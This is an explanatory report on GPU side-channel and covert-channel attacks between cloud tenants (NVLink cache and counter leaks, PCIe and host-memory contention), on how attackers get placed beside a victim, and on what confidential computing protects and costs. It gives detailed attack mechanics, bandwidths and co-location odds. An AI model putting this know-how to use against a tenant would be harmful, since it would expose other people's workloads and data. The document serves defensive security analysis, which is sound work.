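*Spy in the GPU-box* (Dutta, Naghibijouybari and colleagues, 2023), which appeared as a preprint in 2022, described the first attack of this kind. The attack ran on an NVIDIA DGX-1, a server with eight P100 GPUs joined by NVLink. A program running on one of these GPUs can reserve memory on another and read it over the link. The researchers found that the data is then stored in the L2 cache of the GPU that holds the memory, not the one that reads it.

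A spy on one GPU can fill part of its neighbour's cache without running anything there. It then uses a standard Prime+Probe attack, timing reads of its own data to detect whether another program has pushed that data out of the cache. A read over the link between the GPUs took about 630 clock cycles when the data was still in the neighbour's cache, and about 950 when it had been pushed out.

Used as a covert channel, this carried 3.95 megabytes per second with a 1.3% error rate, for a capacity of roughly 28 million bits per second. Sending a gigabyte of model weights at that rate would take less than five minutes, compared with about three days through the shared TLB on Ampere cards.

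Dutta and colleagues also tried two side channels. In the first, a classifier identified which of six NVIDIA sample programs was running on the other GPU, with 99.91% accuracy over 7,200 test recordings. The six programs were quite different, which made them easy to tell apart. In the second, the victim trained a small neural network to recognise handwritten digits, and the spy counted displaced cache entries. The average count rose from 5,653 for a network with 64 neurons in its hidden layer to 10,197 for one with 512. The researchers present this as a proof of concept and report no accuracy for it. They ran all these tests in a quiet environment and expected other programs to add noise.

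The attack works only if the spy can reserve memory on the victim's GPU. On the DGX-1, both programs ran under one operating system that let them use every GPU. A VM with passthrough sees only the GPUs assigned to it, so a stranger in a separate VM couldn't reserve memory on the clinic's GPU. Hiding other tenants' GPUs from each container should have a similar effect.

### What NVLink traffic reveals

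*NVBleed*, which several of the same researchers published in 2025, uses the traffic on the links and doesn't need access to the victim's memory. The spy can observe that traffic in two ways.

One is to read performance counters. Each GPU counts the data that it sends and receives over NVLink, and these totals rise when another program uses the link. The other is to time transfers. If a link can carry $B$ bytes per second and somebody else is using $b$ of them, a transfer of $S$ bytes takes roughly

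$$t \approx \frac{S}{B-b}$$

seconds. A spy who knows $S$ and $B$ can therefore estimate $b$ from the delay. Real links don't share their bandwidth this neatly, but the delays can be large. In *Beyond the Bridge* (2024), an earlier study with two V100 GPUs, the receiver measured about 28,000 clock cycles when the sender was quiet and 68,000 when it was using the link. The covert channel in *Beyond the Bridge* reached 33 kbit/s.

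The timing channel in *NVBleed* was about twice as fast, at just over 70 kbit/s with 4.78% errors. Allowing for those errors, its capacity is about 50 kbit/s, far below the cache channel's but above that of the TLB channel between MIG instances.

The researchers then tried to identify what a victim was running on other GPUs in the same machine. The best F1 score for distinguishing 18 scientific and machine-learning programs was 97.78%, compared with about 6% for guessing. In a second experiment, the victim used Blender, a 3D graphics program that can spread its work over several GPUs, and the spy tried to identify which cartoon character Blender was drawing. The best F1 score was 91.56%.

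### The test between virtual machines on Google Cloud

The researchers repeated the Blender experiment with the victim and spy in separate VMs. Both VMs were in Google's us-west1-a zone, and each had two whole V100s. GPUs 0 and 1 belonged to the victim's VM, and GPUs 2 and 3 to the spy's. An NVLink connection joined GPU 1 to GPU 2, even though Google had assigned them to different VMs.

The victim's copy of Blender moved 3D object data between GPU 0 and GPU 1 while the spy read GPU 2's counter for data received over NVLink. The counter showed spikes that followed the victim's work, in a consistent pattern for each character. It didn't record all of the victim's traffic, but its readings correlated with that traffic.

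Unexpectedly, a counter on GPU 2 changed with the victim's traffic between GPUs 0 and 1. The researchers stress that the leak appears even though this traffic doesn't cross the link to GPU 2. Perhaps the GPUs exchange some control traffic whenever one of them is busy, or the counter includes more than its name suggests. The correlation is enough for an attack, but it is hard to predict which other machines have the same leak without knowing the cause.

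The researchers measured how much the signal revealed by having the victim draw 50 characters from Blender's own films. They trained classifiers on 80% of the recordings and tested them on the rest. The best classifier had an F1 score of 88.57%, compared with 2% for guessing. The score without a VM boundary was only three points higher, so the boundary seems to have made little difference.

The classifier used both timing delays and counters, so the 88.57% can't be attributed to the counters alone. The recorded spikes do show that the counter signal crossed between the VMs. It is less clear that timing alone would be enough between VMs. Using only timing, the researchers still identified characters with an F1 score above 83%, but they don't say that this test used the two-VM setup.

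In the test, every character appeared against the same background, from the same camera angle and at the same resolution. An animation studio's real scenes would contain several characters and change constantly, and an attacker probably wouldn't have recordings of them to train on. The test is better evidence that information crosses between VMs than that an attacker could find out what a studio is working on.

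The test refutes the simplest argument for passthrough's security, that a tenant with whole GPUs shares nothing with its neighbours. But the researchers controlled both VMs and observed no other customer, so the test doesn't show how often Google would give linked GPUs to two unrelated customers.

NVIDIA's 2019 restriction on performance counters offers little protection here, because the tenant administers its own VM. Limiting how often the spy can read the counters offers little more, since the F1 score for characters was still above 40% at one reading per second. Neither NVIDIA nor Google appears to have responded publicly to the findings.

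Newer servers connect GPUs through switch chips instead of the V100s' direct links. *The Serialized Bridge* (2026), a performance study of confidential computing on NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs, describes a server with eight B300s. Software on the host partitions the switch network before a tenant's VM starts, and the tenant receives a group of one, two, four or eight GPUs. Without direct links between tenants' GPUs, the counter leak might disappear, or it might persist in some form inside the switches. No published experiment appears to have repeated the Google test on such a server.

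### Delays on the PCIe bus

Tenants without NVLink still have to move data between the CPU and their GPUs, usually over PCIe. (Grace Hopper uses its own processor link instead, and Nazaraliyev and colleagues tested that chip only with both tenants on one GPU.)

*LockedDown* (Side, Yao and Zhang, 2022) showed how copying by one VM delays copying by another. A GPU can fetch data from the CPU's memory without the CPU handling each byte, but only if the operating system keeps that data in place during the transfer. Memory held in place this way is called page-locked or pinned. Data in ordinary memory needs an extra copy first, which slows the transfer so much that the bus is never very busy. On an RTX 6000, ordinary copies used about 30% of the bus's bandwidth, while copies from pinned memory used more than 77%.

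On an idle bus, the spy's small copy took 8 to 9 microseconds. This hardly changed when the neighbour repeatedly copied 4 KB at a time. Once the neighbour's copies were larger than 16 KB, the spy's fastest copy took longer than its slowest on an idle bus. The delay grew with the size of the neighbour's copies, which is consistent with the small copy having to wait for the large one to finish. At the speed Side and colleagues measured, a 512 KB copy occupies the bus for about 43 microseconds, five times as long as the spy's copy.

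They used these delays to send data between two VMs on Chameleon, a cloud for researchers. The capacities in this table are approximate, because many of the errors were extra bits rather than flipped bits.

| Test | Raw rate | Error rate | Capacity after errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| V100, no other work | 20 kbit/s | 0.3% | About 19 kbit/s |
| RTX 6000, no other work | 64 kbit/s | 0.9% | About 59 kbit/s |
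| RTX 6000, three other VMs training image models | 60 kbit/s | 3.9% | About 46 kbit/s |
| RTX 6000, faster version with synchronisation | 90 kbit/s | 1.4% | About 80 kbit/s |
| RTX 6000, same version with very heavy PCIe traffic | 88 kbit/s | 15.7% | About 33 kbit/s |

The channel worked across a real hypervisor boundary, and three busy neighbours disrupted it only slightly. But the two VMs had vGPUs on the same card, so the result is direct evidence about time-sliced sharing and only indirect evidence about tenants with separate GPUs.

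Side and colleagues showed that copying can leak information between VMs that share a time-sliced GPU, although Jin and colleagues had ruled out the PCIe bus as a target. Side and colleagues also tried several older GPU covert channels between the same VMs, but none worked, so the vGPU boundary did block some channels.

Two separate GPUs usually have fewer PCIe connections in common. Side and colleagues note that a GPU in an ordinary computer has its own dedicated lanes to the CPU. In servers with many GPUs, several devices often sit behind one PCIe switch and share its connection to the CPU. In a 2021 study by Tan and colleagues, an attacker used such shared lanes to observe a GPU's traffic through a different device, such as a network card. Side and colleagues say the attack could steal neural networks and record keystrokes, but they doubt that many real machines have the necessary layout.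 That doubt is reasonable for desktops but less so for GPU servers.

*Memory Under Siege* (2025), a survey of attacks on memory, reports that Zhao and colleagues extracted the characteristics of GPU workloads from PCIe congestion.

These attacks all need a victim that moves a lot of data over the bus. Training an image model is a good target because the program keeps fetching new images. A batch of 256 colour images, each 224 pixels square, takes up nearly 40 MB even at one byte per colour value. Web browsing is also a good target. In a test outside the cloud, Side and colleagues identified websites from PCIe delays with up to 95.2% accuracy, or 90.6% in the Tor browser. A language model that fits on its GPU is a poor target. A 1,000-token prompt takes up 4 to 8 KB, depending on the number format, and copies of 4 KB were almost invisible in the *LockedDown* tests. A spy did identify models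 from PCIe traffic in *Veiled Pathways*, but those models were sending their weights over the bus.

### Competition for the server's main memory

Two GPUs can share main memory even if they have no NVLink and use separate PCIe connections. *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem* (Song, Cao and colleagues, November 2026) showed that this sharing is enough for a weak signal to pass between them.

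When a GPU writes to main memory, the IOMMU translates the address. It keeps recent translations in a small cache and looks up the others in tables, which are also in main memory. Both the data and the table lookups go through the memory controller, the circuit that handles all reads and writes to a group of memory chips. In this attack, the spy's GPU repeatedly reads the spy's own pinned memory and times each read. If the victim's GPU is writing to memory through the same controller, the reads take slightly longer.

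The number of different pages the victim writes to affected the spy's reads more than the amount of data did. At a steady 4 GB per second, writes spread over a large area slowed the spy's reads by 80 nanoseconds, while the same amount written repeatedly to a small area gave no useful signal. This suggests that the table lookups cause most of the delay, since a small area needs few translations. To check this, the researchers switched off the IOMMU's translation on their workstation. The signal vanished, then returned when they switched translation back on.

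A second test located the contention, using a server with two CPUs that each have their own memory controller. The spy's reads normally took 845 nanoseconds. They took 336 nanoseconds longer when the victim used the same controller as the spy, but only 0.3 nanoseconds longer when the victim used the other one.

The covert channel is slow. At 20 bits per second, one 512-bit message arrived without errors, and three shorter messages had error rates of 1% to 2%. The error rate was 0.5% in a test at 50 bits per second, but about 9% at 100. After allowing for errors, doubling the speed from 50 to 100 raises the usable rate only from 48 to about 56 bits per second. Sending a 256-bit key would take about 13 seconds at 20 bits per second, and sending a gigabyte of model weights would take about four and a half years at the usable rate of 56.

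Song and colleagues also spied on language models that kept some of their data in the CPU's memory. On the workstation, a model's activity slowed the spy's reads by only about 6 nanoseconds, while the normal read time could drift by 250 to 400 nanoseconds within a minute, so the spy had to compare each half-second with the ones just before it. It still detected nine of ten requests reserved for testing.

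On the two-CPU server the signal was stronger, and the spy could estimate the length of an answer from how long the slowdown lasted. The researchers report a rank correlation of 0.99 between the estimated and true lengths when they fixed the length of each answer. A correlation of 1 would mean that the spy put every answer in the right order. The 0.99 figure covers only runs in which the spy correctly separated one request from the next, which happened in six of nine attempts with the three larger models. When the model could stop by itself, the correlation was between 0.71 and 0.80. For sorting answers into short, medium and long, the method usually did no better than a crude measure of how busy the victim was.

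They used the same timing to guess whether a model had refused a request, since a refusal is often shorter than an answer. With the smallest model, the guesses were right about 95% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. With a 14-billion-parameter model, they were right 65% and 82% of the time in two runs, but the method failed in a third run. It didn't work with Mistral-7B, which answered nearly all the prompts it was expected to refuse. If the clinic's model did give short refusals, a stranger might learn that it had refused someone's request, but not what the request was.

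The attack works only if the victim writes steadily from the GPU to the CPU's memory; data going the other way had almost no effect. Requests must arrive one at a time, with at least a couple of seconds between them. The server's memory must already be busy, although the spy can create that load itself. In tests with vLLM, a widely used program for serving language models, the spy did no better than guessing. vLLM moved its key-value cache to the CPU's memory in short bursts, and even 48 simultaneous requests didn't produce a readable signal.

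The researchers estimated from a series of artificial tests that a leak requires at least about 2 GB of writes per second. Providers shouldn't treat this as a safe limit, because it comes from a single run on one rented server, and small models on the workstation leaked while writing less than 1 GB per second.

None of the tests involved a virtual machine. A spy could detect the signal from a container and from a separate unprivileged account, but the attacks on language models ran between ordinary processes. There is reason to expect the signal between VMs too, because passthrough depends on the IOMMU's address translation, so a provider can't switch that translation off to remove the signal. But hypervisors often manage a VM's memory in very large pages, which need fewer translations and might weaken the signal. The researchers' test of larger pages was inconclusive.

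The researchers tested two defences. Putting the tenants on different memory controllers almost eliminated the signal, as the two-CPU experiment shows. Having the victim keep writing to a constant 256 MB of memory, whatever else it was doing, reduced the spy's accuracy to chance. This uses extra bandwidth, but the researchers didn't measure how much in a real service. They planned to inform hardware and cloud vendors, so there is no vendor reply yet.

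### What the victim has to be doing

| Shared part | Work that produces a signal | Strongest boundary crossed in a test | Separate GPUs? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another GPU's L2 cache, over NVLink | Almost any use of GPU memory | Processes under one operating system | Yes |
| NVLink traffic | Moving data between the victim's own GPUs | Two VMs on Google Cloud | Yes |
| PCIe bus | Large or frequent copies between CPU and GPU | Two VMs on a research cloud | No, two vGPUs on one card |
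| Main memory | Steady writes from the GPU to many pages of CPU memory | Containers and user accounts | Yes |

The cache attack depends least on what the victim does, but it needs a kind of access that passthrough removes. The other three attacks depend on data leaving the victim's GPU. If the clinic's model fits on one GPU and handles only text, very little data leaves it, so a tenant on another GPU in the server would have almost nothing to measure.

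If the clinic used a larger model and kept part of it in the CPU's memory, the PCIe bus would carry a steady stream of weights to the GPU and some data back. If it rented two GPUs and split every layer between them, the GPUs would have to exchange results over NVLink many times for each token. The only signal known to cross between VMs with separate GPUs was found on NVLink. However, the Google test used a graphics program, and nobody appears to have tried to identify a language model or count its tokens from another VM in this way.

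## How an attacker comes to share hardware with a victim

Nearly every experiment so far, including Jin and colleagues' attacks between VMs, began with the attacker and the victim already on the same hardware. An attacker who wanted to spy on the clinic would first have to get onto the clinic's GPU and then check whether the attempt had worked.

### Who rents out parts of a GPU

Fractional GPUs have become an ordinary cloud product. Azure's NVadsA10 v5 series, which Jin and colleagues copied in their laboratory, was available in five regions when Microsoft launched it in 2022 and in 48 by 2025. Amazon Web Services (AWS) followed in July 2025. AWS's *Announcing general availability of Amazon EC2 G6f instances with fractional GPUs* (2025) calls them its first instances with GPU partitioning. Google's version became generally available in 2026, at first in a single zone, according to Strzelczyk,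 in *G4 Fractional VMs are now available on Google Cloud!*

The table lists one NVIDIA card from each of five providers. The data comes from the AWS and Google announcements and from the size lists that Microsoft, Alibaba Cloud and Tencent Cloud publish. The last column assumes that the provider fills the card with the smallest slices it offers.

| Provider | Card | Smallest slice | Most neighbours |
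|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Azure | A10 | 1/6 (4 GB) | 5 |
| Alibaba Cloud | A10 | 1/12 (2 GB) | 11 |
| Tencent Cloud | A10 | 1/4 | 3 |
| AWS | L4 | 1/8 (3 GB) | 7 |
| Google Cloud | RTX PRO 6000 | 1/8 | 7 |

Vultr also belongs on the list, as its *Explore GPU Variants* (2025) confirms. Microsoft also sells one-sixth shares of an AMD card, the Radeon Pro V710.

Microsoft and Alibaba Cloud don't state in their size lists who gets the rest of the card. But a customer can rent just one sixth of a card, and a provider that left the rest empty would lose the saving that makes slices worth selling. Jin and colleagues' timing measurements on Azure and Vultr also suggest that other VMs were taking turns on the cards the researchers rented.

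Providers sell these slices largely for graphics, such as virtual desktops and cloud gaming. Tencent Cloud stopped selling one line of vGPU instances meant for computing because NVIDIA no longer offered the licence, and its notice, *Discontinuing the vGPU-based GN7 GPU Computing Instance Specifications*, directs customers to its rendering instances. However, Microsoft lists small language models among the uses of its AMD slices, and Alibaba Cloud recommends its slices for image and speech recognition, so a clinic with a small model could plausibly run it on one.

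None of the slices in the table comes from an A100 or H100, the cards used in most of the MIG experiments. Puzl Cloud, where Zhang and colleagues ran their test, is still the clearest example of a provider renting MIG slices to separate accounts. Google Cloud says its slices use NVIDIA's vGPU technology. The card it slices supports at most four MIG instances, so some of the card's eight VMs would have to take turns whether or not Google also uses MIG.

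Much GPU sharing happens within a single organisation. Alibaba Cloud's *What is cGPU?* describes software that lets isolated containers share one card, and a hospital could use it to divide its own GPU among departments. One department might then spy on another, but an outsider couldn't rent a share of that GPU. If a company rents a whole GPU and resells parts of it, however, strangers can become co-tenants, even though the original cloud provider has only one customer for that GPU.

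The largest AI jobs take up whole machines. AWS's *Accelerated computing Amazon EC2 instance types* lists the GB200, one of NVIDIA's largest systems, only in groups of 36 to 72 GPUs. A customer who fills such a group with one training job shares it with no other tenant.

### A simple estimate of the odds

The following calculation is illustrative, since providers don't publish how many cards they have or how they assign them. Suppose the clinic's VM is equally likely to be on any of $N$ GPUs, and the stranger has VMs on $k$ different ones. The chance that they share a card is

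$$P = \frac{k}{N}$$

If a cloud places a victim's VM at random on one of 1,000 GPUs, an attacker with VMs on 20 of them has a 2% chance of sharing the victim's card. To reach 50%, the attacker would need VMs on 500 cards at once, which would cost $500 an hour at an assumed hourly price of $1 per VM.

The formula also assumes that the clinic's card has room. If other customers have already filled it, the chance is zero however many VMs the stranger rents. Small slices leave more openings, but they also allow more neighbours, whose activity adds noise.

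For attacks between separate GPUs in one server, the attacker's chances depend on the number of servers instead. If the 1,000 GPUs are in servers of eight, there are 125 servers, and an attacker with 20 VMs on different servers has a 16% chance of sharing one with the victim. This overstates the chance of a usable placement, because NVBleed's Google Cloud test depended on a direct link between two particular GPUs.

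An attacker can improve these odds by learning where the victim is likely to be. If the clinic's VM has probability $q$ of being in a smaller group of $n$ GPUs, and the stranger gets all $k$ VMs into that group, the chance becomes

$$P = q\,\frac{k}{n}$$

If an attacker can narrow 1,000 GPUs to a group of 50 that has an 80% chance of including the victim's, 20 VMs give a 32% chance of sharing the victim's GPU, up from 2% without the narrowing. Knowing the region and the type of VM would already rule out many GPUs. Knowing how the provider places new VMs could rule out many more, and the experiments on ordinary processors show how much this can matter.

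### Landing beside a target on Amazon in 2009

In *Hey, You, Get Off of My Cloud* (2009), Ristenpart, Tromer and colleagues ran the first large test of whether an attacker could get VMs onto the same physical servers as chosen targets. They studied EC2, Amazon's VM rental service, and did not use GPUs.

Researchers first tried brute force, launching 1,785 small VMs on Amazon's cloud over 18 days and checking whether each shared a machine with any of 1,686 public web servers. The VMs landed on only 78 machines, but those machines also hosted 141 of the target servers, or 8.4%. The first 510 VMs had already found 90% of those 141. Later VMs found few new targets because Amazon tended to reuse the same machines.

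Amazon often put VMs that started at around the same time on the same machine, even when they belonged to different customers. This made it easier for an attacker to share a machine with a particular target. In three runs of ten attempts, the researchers started one victim VM and then, within about five minutes, 20 VMs from another account. In every run, at least one of the 20 shared the victim's machine in four of the ten attempts. A small VM cost $0.10 an hour, so each attempt cost about $2.

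The simple formula gives the brute-force result for an attacker on 78 of about 930 equally likely machines, and the 40% result for an attacker with 20 VMs when there are only 50 such machines. These equivalents are rough, partly because some of the web servers had moved or shut down before the researchers could find them.

An attacker would not have needed to time the launch of their VMs precisely. In another test, Ristenpart and colleagues started 40 victim VMs and then launched 20 attacker VMs every hour. The success rate was about the same two days later, and the attacker VMs eventually reached 24 of the 36 machines that held victims. Ristenpart and colleagues also suggested that an attacker could cause a victim VM to start by sending a service so many requests that it automatically added capacity.

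They also started demonstration servers that two companies offered on EC2, then tried to place their own VMs on the same machines. They succeeded with both of the first company's servers, after launching 40 VMs in one case and 76 in the other. With the second company they succeeded once, but later failed after several rounds of launches. They think the target's machine was full.

These success rates describe Amazon in 2008 and 2009. They don't apply to its present service, let alone to GPU slices.

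### Serverless clouds in 2024

In a serverless cloud, the customer supplies a program and the provider starts and stops copies of it as requests arrive. The customer cannot choose where the copies run. In *Everywhere All at Once*, Zhao, Morrison and colleagues (2024) studied placement on one such service, Google Cloud Run, using three accounts of their own: one attacker and two victims. This study also concerned CPUs.

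In four of six combinations of victim account and data centre, an attacker who launched 4,800 copies of a program on Cloud Run without a plan didn't share a single machine with the victim. In the other two, the attacker's copies shared machines with 81% and 100% of the victim's copies. The results differed because Cloud Run gives each account a preferred set of machines, and the attacker's and victim's sets sometimes happened to overlap.

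The number of copies was also a poor guide to $k$. In one test, Cloud Run placed 800 copies on 75 machines, with 10 or 11 on most of them.

The researchers then found that Cloud Run spreads a program over more machines when demand for it stays high, and used this to scatter their copies widely. The results below are for victims with 100 copies:

| Data centre | Machines the attacker reached | Victim copies beside an attacker | Estimated cost |
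|---|---|---|---|
| us-east1 | 59% | 98% and nearly 100% | $24 |
| us-central1 | 53% | 61% and 90% | $23 |
| us-west1 | 82% | 100% and 100% | $27 |

The third column gives one figure for each victim account. If victims were equally likely to be on any machine, the second and third columns would roughly match. In us-east1 the attacker did far better, so the victims' copies must have been concentrated on machines the attacker had reached. The largest data centre, us-central1, had at least 1,702 machines, and the attacker was on 904 of them at once.

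Cloud Run also has a version that puts each copy in a small VM. In that version, the attacker shared machines with 41% to 97% of the victims' copies.

The low cost does not include the time needed to prepare an account. Providers often limit new accounts to as few as ten copies of a program, and raising the limit can take months of steady use. The researchers reported their findings to Google in August 2023. Google classed them as an abuse risk and passed them to its Trust & Safety team.

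### Do these results apply to GPUs?

No published study appears to have measured how often an attacker can get access to the same GPU as a chosen customer. The nearest evidence comes from the tests at Puzl Cloud and Google, where the researchers did not look for other customers' VMs or containers.

The processor results could overstate or understate how hard it is to share a GPU with a victim. Cloud Run charges little or nothing for idle copies, which is why an attacker could start nearly 29,000 of them for about $25. A wide search using VMs with part of a GPU would be more expensive, because each VM costs more to keep running. But a provider probably has far fewer GPUs of a given type than ordinary servers, so there would be fewer machines to search. When Google offered its fractional VMs in only one zone, anyone looking for a customer of that service knew which zone to try.

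The scheduler, the software that decides where each new program runs, may matter more than either. In *Kumo*, a simulator of serverless clouds, changing only the scheduler changed the odds of sharing a machine by orders of magnitude. A success rate measured at one provider is therefore a poor guide to the rate at another. In *Bit of a Close Talker* (2025), Shao, Nazari and colleagues describe a general method for learning how a serverless scheduler places programs and using that knowledge to share a machine with a victim. They point out that most earlier work studied the side channel and not this step. Nobody seems to have applied such a method to the schedulers that assign GPU slices.

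### Knowing whether it worked

Suppose the stranger now has VMs on 20 cards. The next problem is to find out whether the clinic is on any of them.

In 2009 an attacker could easily get onto the same machine as a victim, because Amazon's internal network addresses revealed which VMs shared a machine. Ristenpart and colleagues checked this method by sending short messages over a covert channel between pairs of their own VMs, and 60 of 62 messages arrived correctly. Zhao and colleagues say clouds have since made such network checks obsolete by giving each customer a separate private network.

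To check whether two programs are on the same machine, researchers now usually use a covert channel. Both programs heavily use the same kind of hardware component at the same time, and if both detect interference, they share a machine. Testing 800 copies of a program two at a time would take 319,600 tests, nearly nine hours and about $645. Zhao and colleagues reduced this to a minute or two and at most $3 by first identifying each machine from its processor's clock and then testing copies in groups.

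The clinic won't run one end of a covert channel for an attacker, so the attacker would need to make the clinic's model do something recognisable or already know its usual pattern of activity. Ristenpart and colleagues tried the first approach on EC2 by sending a burst of requests to a web server while timing their own VM's processor cache accesses. The timings changed for two pairs of VMs that shared a machine, but not for a pair that didn't.

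A similar test might work on a GPU, but only if the clinic's model answers questions from the public. The stranger could then send requests in an irregular pattern and look for the same pattern in the signal from each card.

Fingerprinting doesn't show that a neighbour is the victim either. A classifier might identify the public model a neighbour is running, but many customers could be using the same one.

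False alarms make the search harder, because most of the stranger's cards won't have the clinic on them. Suppose each attempt uses 20 cards and has the 2% chance from earlier of reaching the clinic, and that the test detects the clinic 95% of the time and gives a false alarm on 1% of other cards. In 1,000 attempts, the stranger would share a card with the clinic about 20 times, and the test would detect it in about 19 of those. It would also give about 200 false alarms, so more than nine in ten alarms would be wrong. Requiring a card to pass the test twice would leave about 18 correct alarms and two false ones, but only if the errors were independent. They might not be, because a neighbour whose work resembles the clinic's could pass both times.

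Laboratory experiments avoid nearly all of this, because the researchers know which card the victim is on and when it starts work, and they usually keep other programs off the card. *Last-Level Cache Side-Channel Attacks Are Feasible in the Modern Public Cloud* (Zhao, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) reports that, for processors, other tenants' activity makes the side channel much noisier in a real cloud than in the laboratory, but that attacks are still feasible.

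Ristenpart and colleagues distinguish attackers who want one particular victim from those who would accept any victim. The second kind wouldn't need to find the clinic. Someone who wanted to collect browsing habits from virtual desktops, for example, could rent a slice of a GPU and record the activity of whoever was next to it. The chance of success would depend on how often the neighbouring slices are in use, which may not be often, judging by the little-used cards that Jin and colleagues sampled.

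## Isolation measures and what they cost

The clinic can't choose the tenants it shares hardware with, but it and its provider can limit what those tenants learn about it. The options range from hiding a few sensor readings, which costs very little, to renting a whole server, which can cost more than fifty times as much as a slice of a GPU.

### What confidential computing protects

An ordinary hypervisor can read the memory of every VM it runs. Confidential computing takes that access away. The CPU encrypts a VM's memory with keys that the hypervisor never holds, and it detects attempts to tamper with the memory. Gu, Stephen and colleagues (2025), in *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified*, describe how NVIDIA extended this protection to GPUs with Hopper, the H100's generation. (They are a different team from the one behind *Behind Bars*.)

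A GPU can't read a confidential VM's memory directly, so the VM's driver encrypts the data and puts it in an unprotected area called a bounce buffer. The GPU copies the data from there and decrypts it. According to Nertney and Mandakolathur, the same message looks different each time it crosses the bus, and the receiver can detect altered or repeated messages.

Programs inside the GPU work on decrypted data at normal speed. The H100's memory isn't encrypted either, because it sits in the same package as the processor, and hardware firewalls stop the rest of the server from reading it. The RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell uses external memory chips and encrypts the traffic to them (NVIDIA, 2025).

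In confidential mode, Hopper GPUs don't encrypt the data they send each other over NVLink. NVIDIA therefore supports multi-GPU confidential computing on Hopper only when one VM receives all eight GPUs in the server and the four switches between them. Blackwell GPUs encrypt NVLink traffic.

The clinic can check this for itself through attestation, in which the GPU uses a key built into the chip to sign a report on its firmware and settings, and the clinic's software checks the report. The GPU releases its encryption keys only after the whole chain of checks succeeds, according to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026). The report describes the clinic's own GPU, so it wouldn't show who else was using the server.

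Confidential mode also disables the GPU's performance counters. Developers who need them can start the GPU in a separate development mode, but attestation then fails, so a provider couldn't leave the counters on undetected. NVIDIA also restricts the baseboard management controller, a small computer that technicians use to manage a server remotely. The controller can normally read a GPU's temperature and performance counters, but in confidential mode it gets only general information about the card's health.

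Nertney and Mandakolathur discuss this management controller under the heading "Side-Channel Attacks" and performance counters straight after it, but they don't discuss timing there. NVIDIA's first white paper on the subject, from 2023, makes a broader claim. Gu and colleagues, the *Behind Bars* team, report that its summary of threats lists cache and TLB side channels as mitigated. But the accompanying text on side channels again covers only the management controller and the counters, so outsiders have little to check.

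### Why encryption doesn't hide timing

Encryption hides a message's contents but not its timing or approximate length. With NVIDIA's method, a 4 KB message is still about 4 KB after encryption. Encryption therefore doesn't stop a spy on the PCIe bus from measuring the delays caused by another tenant's data transfers.

Encryption makes even less difference inside the GPU, where the clinic's model launches the same kernels on decrypted data at nearly the same intervals as it would without encryption. A spy who can detect those launches can count tokens without decrypting anything.

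The design also leaves some information about messages exposed, although *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* concludes that it secures bulk data. The driver in a confidential VM sends management requests to a processor on the GPU through a queue in memory. The paper reports that the requests are encrypted but the data that organises the queue is not. An operator who located the queue could presumably see how many requests were passing through it, and when. A co-tenant in another VM couldn't normally read that memory, so this leak matters mainly to tenants who distrust their provider.

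The provider could also put a current probe on the GPU's power cable, as Kimpson did. NVIDIA says confidential mode covers basic physical attacks, such as reading data from the PCIe bus, but not sophisticated ones. It doesn't say whether measuring power counts as basic or sophisticated.

Confidential mode may weaken the timing signal on the PCIe bus as a side effect. In *LockedDown*, a victim's copies filled the bus only when they used pinned memory, and confidential mode sends data through the bounce buffer instead. On early H100 systems, encryption limited these transfers to about 4 GB per second, a third of the speed reported in *LockedDown*, so a neighbour might see smaller delays. But Blackwell GPUs paired with suitable CPUs can encrypt data on the link itself and skip the bounce buffer, which would restore the speed and might restore the signal. Nobody appears to have tested the PCIe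 attack in either setup.

### What confidential computing costs

NVIDIA says in a post on its developer site that language models in confidential mode run at up to 98% of their normal speed. That is the best case, so the clinic can't use the figure to predict how much its own model would slow down.

The slowdown depends mostly on how much data crosses the bus. A text model that fits on its GPU should lose very little speed. A model that keeps 8 GB of weights in the CPU's memory and fetches them repeatedly would need two seconds for each full transfer at 4 GB per second, compared with about 0.7 seconds at the speed in *LockedDown*. Such models are also the most exposed to spying over PCIe, so the tenants with the most reason to want protection could also be slowed the most by it.

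Some software features don't work either. NVIDIA's August 2025 release notes list MPS, direct transfers between the GPU and other devices, and functions that let computing and graphics programs share data. Production use also requires a licence, though research and trials are free.

### Confidential computing on a shared card

The clinic rents only a slice of an H100, so it would need a form of confidential computing that works with MIG. NVIDIA's 2023 white paper described three confidential arrangements, in which a VM gets a MIG slice, one whole GPU or several GPUs. According to Gu and colleagues, NVIDIA released drivers for a single confidential GPU in February 2024 and for several in February 2025. They couldn't test the MIG version because NVIDIA hadn't released a driver for it.

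In 2026, NVIDIA's confidential computing (CC) mode still lacked support for MIG and vGPU. NVIDIA's *Reference Implementations*, which describes a production release from May of that year, states that "MIG and vGPU are not supported in CC mode". NVIDIA's *Appendix A. Validated Configuration Profile Template* confirms this.

NVIDIA's marketing has confused some customers about whether MIG and Confidential Computing work together. In the forum thread *MIG + Confidential Computing*, a user who couldn't get them to work together was told that NVIDIA didn't support the combination. The user then pointed to a product page that still advertised it. In another thread, *Multi-Tenant Support in NVIDIA Confidential Computing (CC) on a Single GPU*, a user noticed that the newer white paper no longer included the combination.

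For now, the clinic can get confidential computing only by renting a whole GPU. Having the card to itself would provide much of its protection against neighbours, even without encryption, because attacks through shared TLBs, memory barriers or access counters need another tenant on the same card.

The clinic might still share the server. NVIDIA's August 2025 software added support for several confidential VMs on one machine, each with its own Hopper GPU, and these VMs could still compete for the PCIe bus and main memory. In the 2026 design for containers, every GPU on the server has to be in confidential mode, so a neighbour would have no performance counters either. This should stop the counter-based half of the attack that crossed between VMs on Google Cloud.

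If NVIDIA releases a MIG version, it will need separate testing. Disabling the counters wouldn't stop Gu and colleagues' spy program, because it only times its own memory reads.

### Restricting sensors: the PLATYPUS precedent

Processor makers faced a similar problem in 2020. Intel processors have built-in energy meters, and Linux let any user read them. The PLATYPUS attack used these readings to recover encryption keys, including keys from SGX enclaves. These are protected areas on Intel processors, meant to stop even the machine's administrator from inspecting the code inside.

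In response, Linux restricted the meters to administrators, which protected users from one another. That couldn't protect an enclave from the administrator, so Intel also changed the readings. On machines with SGX enabled, the meter instead reports an estimate that no longer differs when the same instruction runs on different data.

A cloud provider that runs the GPU driver can use permissions to hide the card's power readings from tenants in containers. This would block the measurement that Fu and colleagues took from inside a container. When tenants run their own drivers, the provider has to withhold the readings at a level the tenants can't change, as NVIDIA's vGPU software does.

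Intel's second fix would protect GPUs less. It hides small differences caused by data but still reveals how hard the processor is working, and the Energon classifier needed little more than that to recognise a model.

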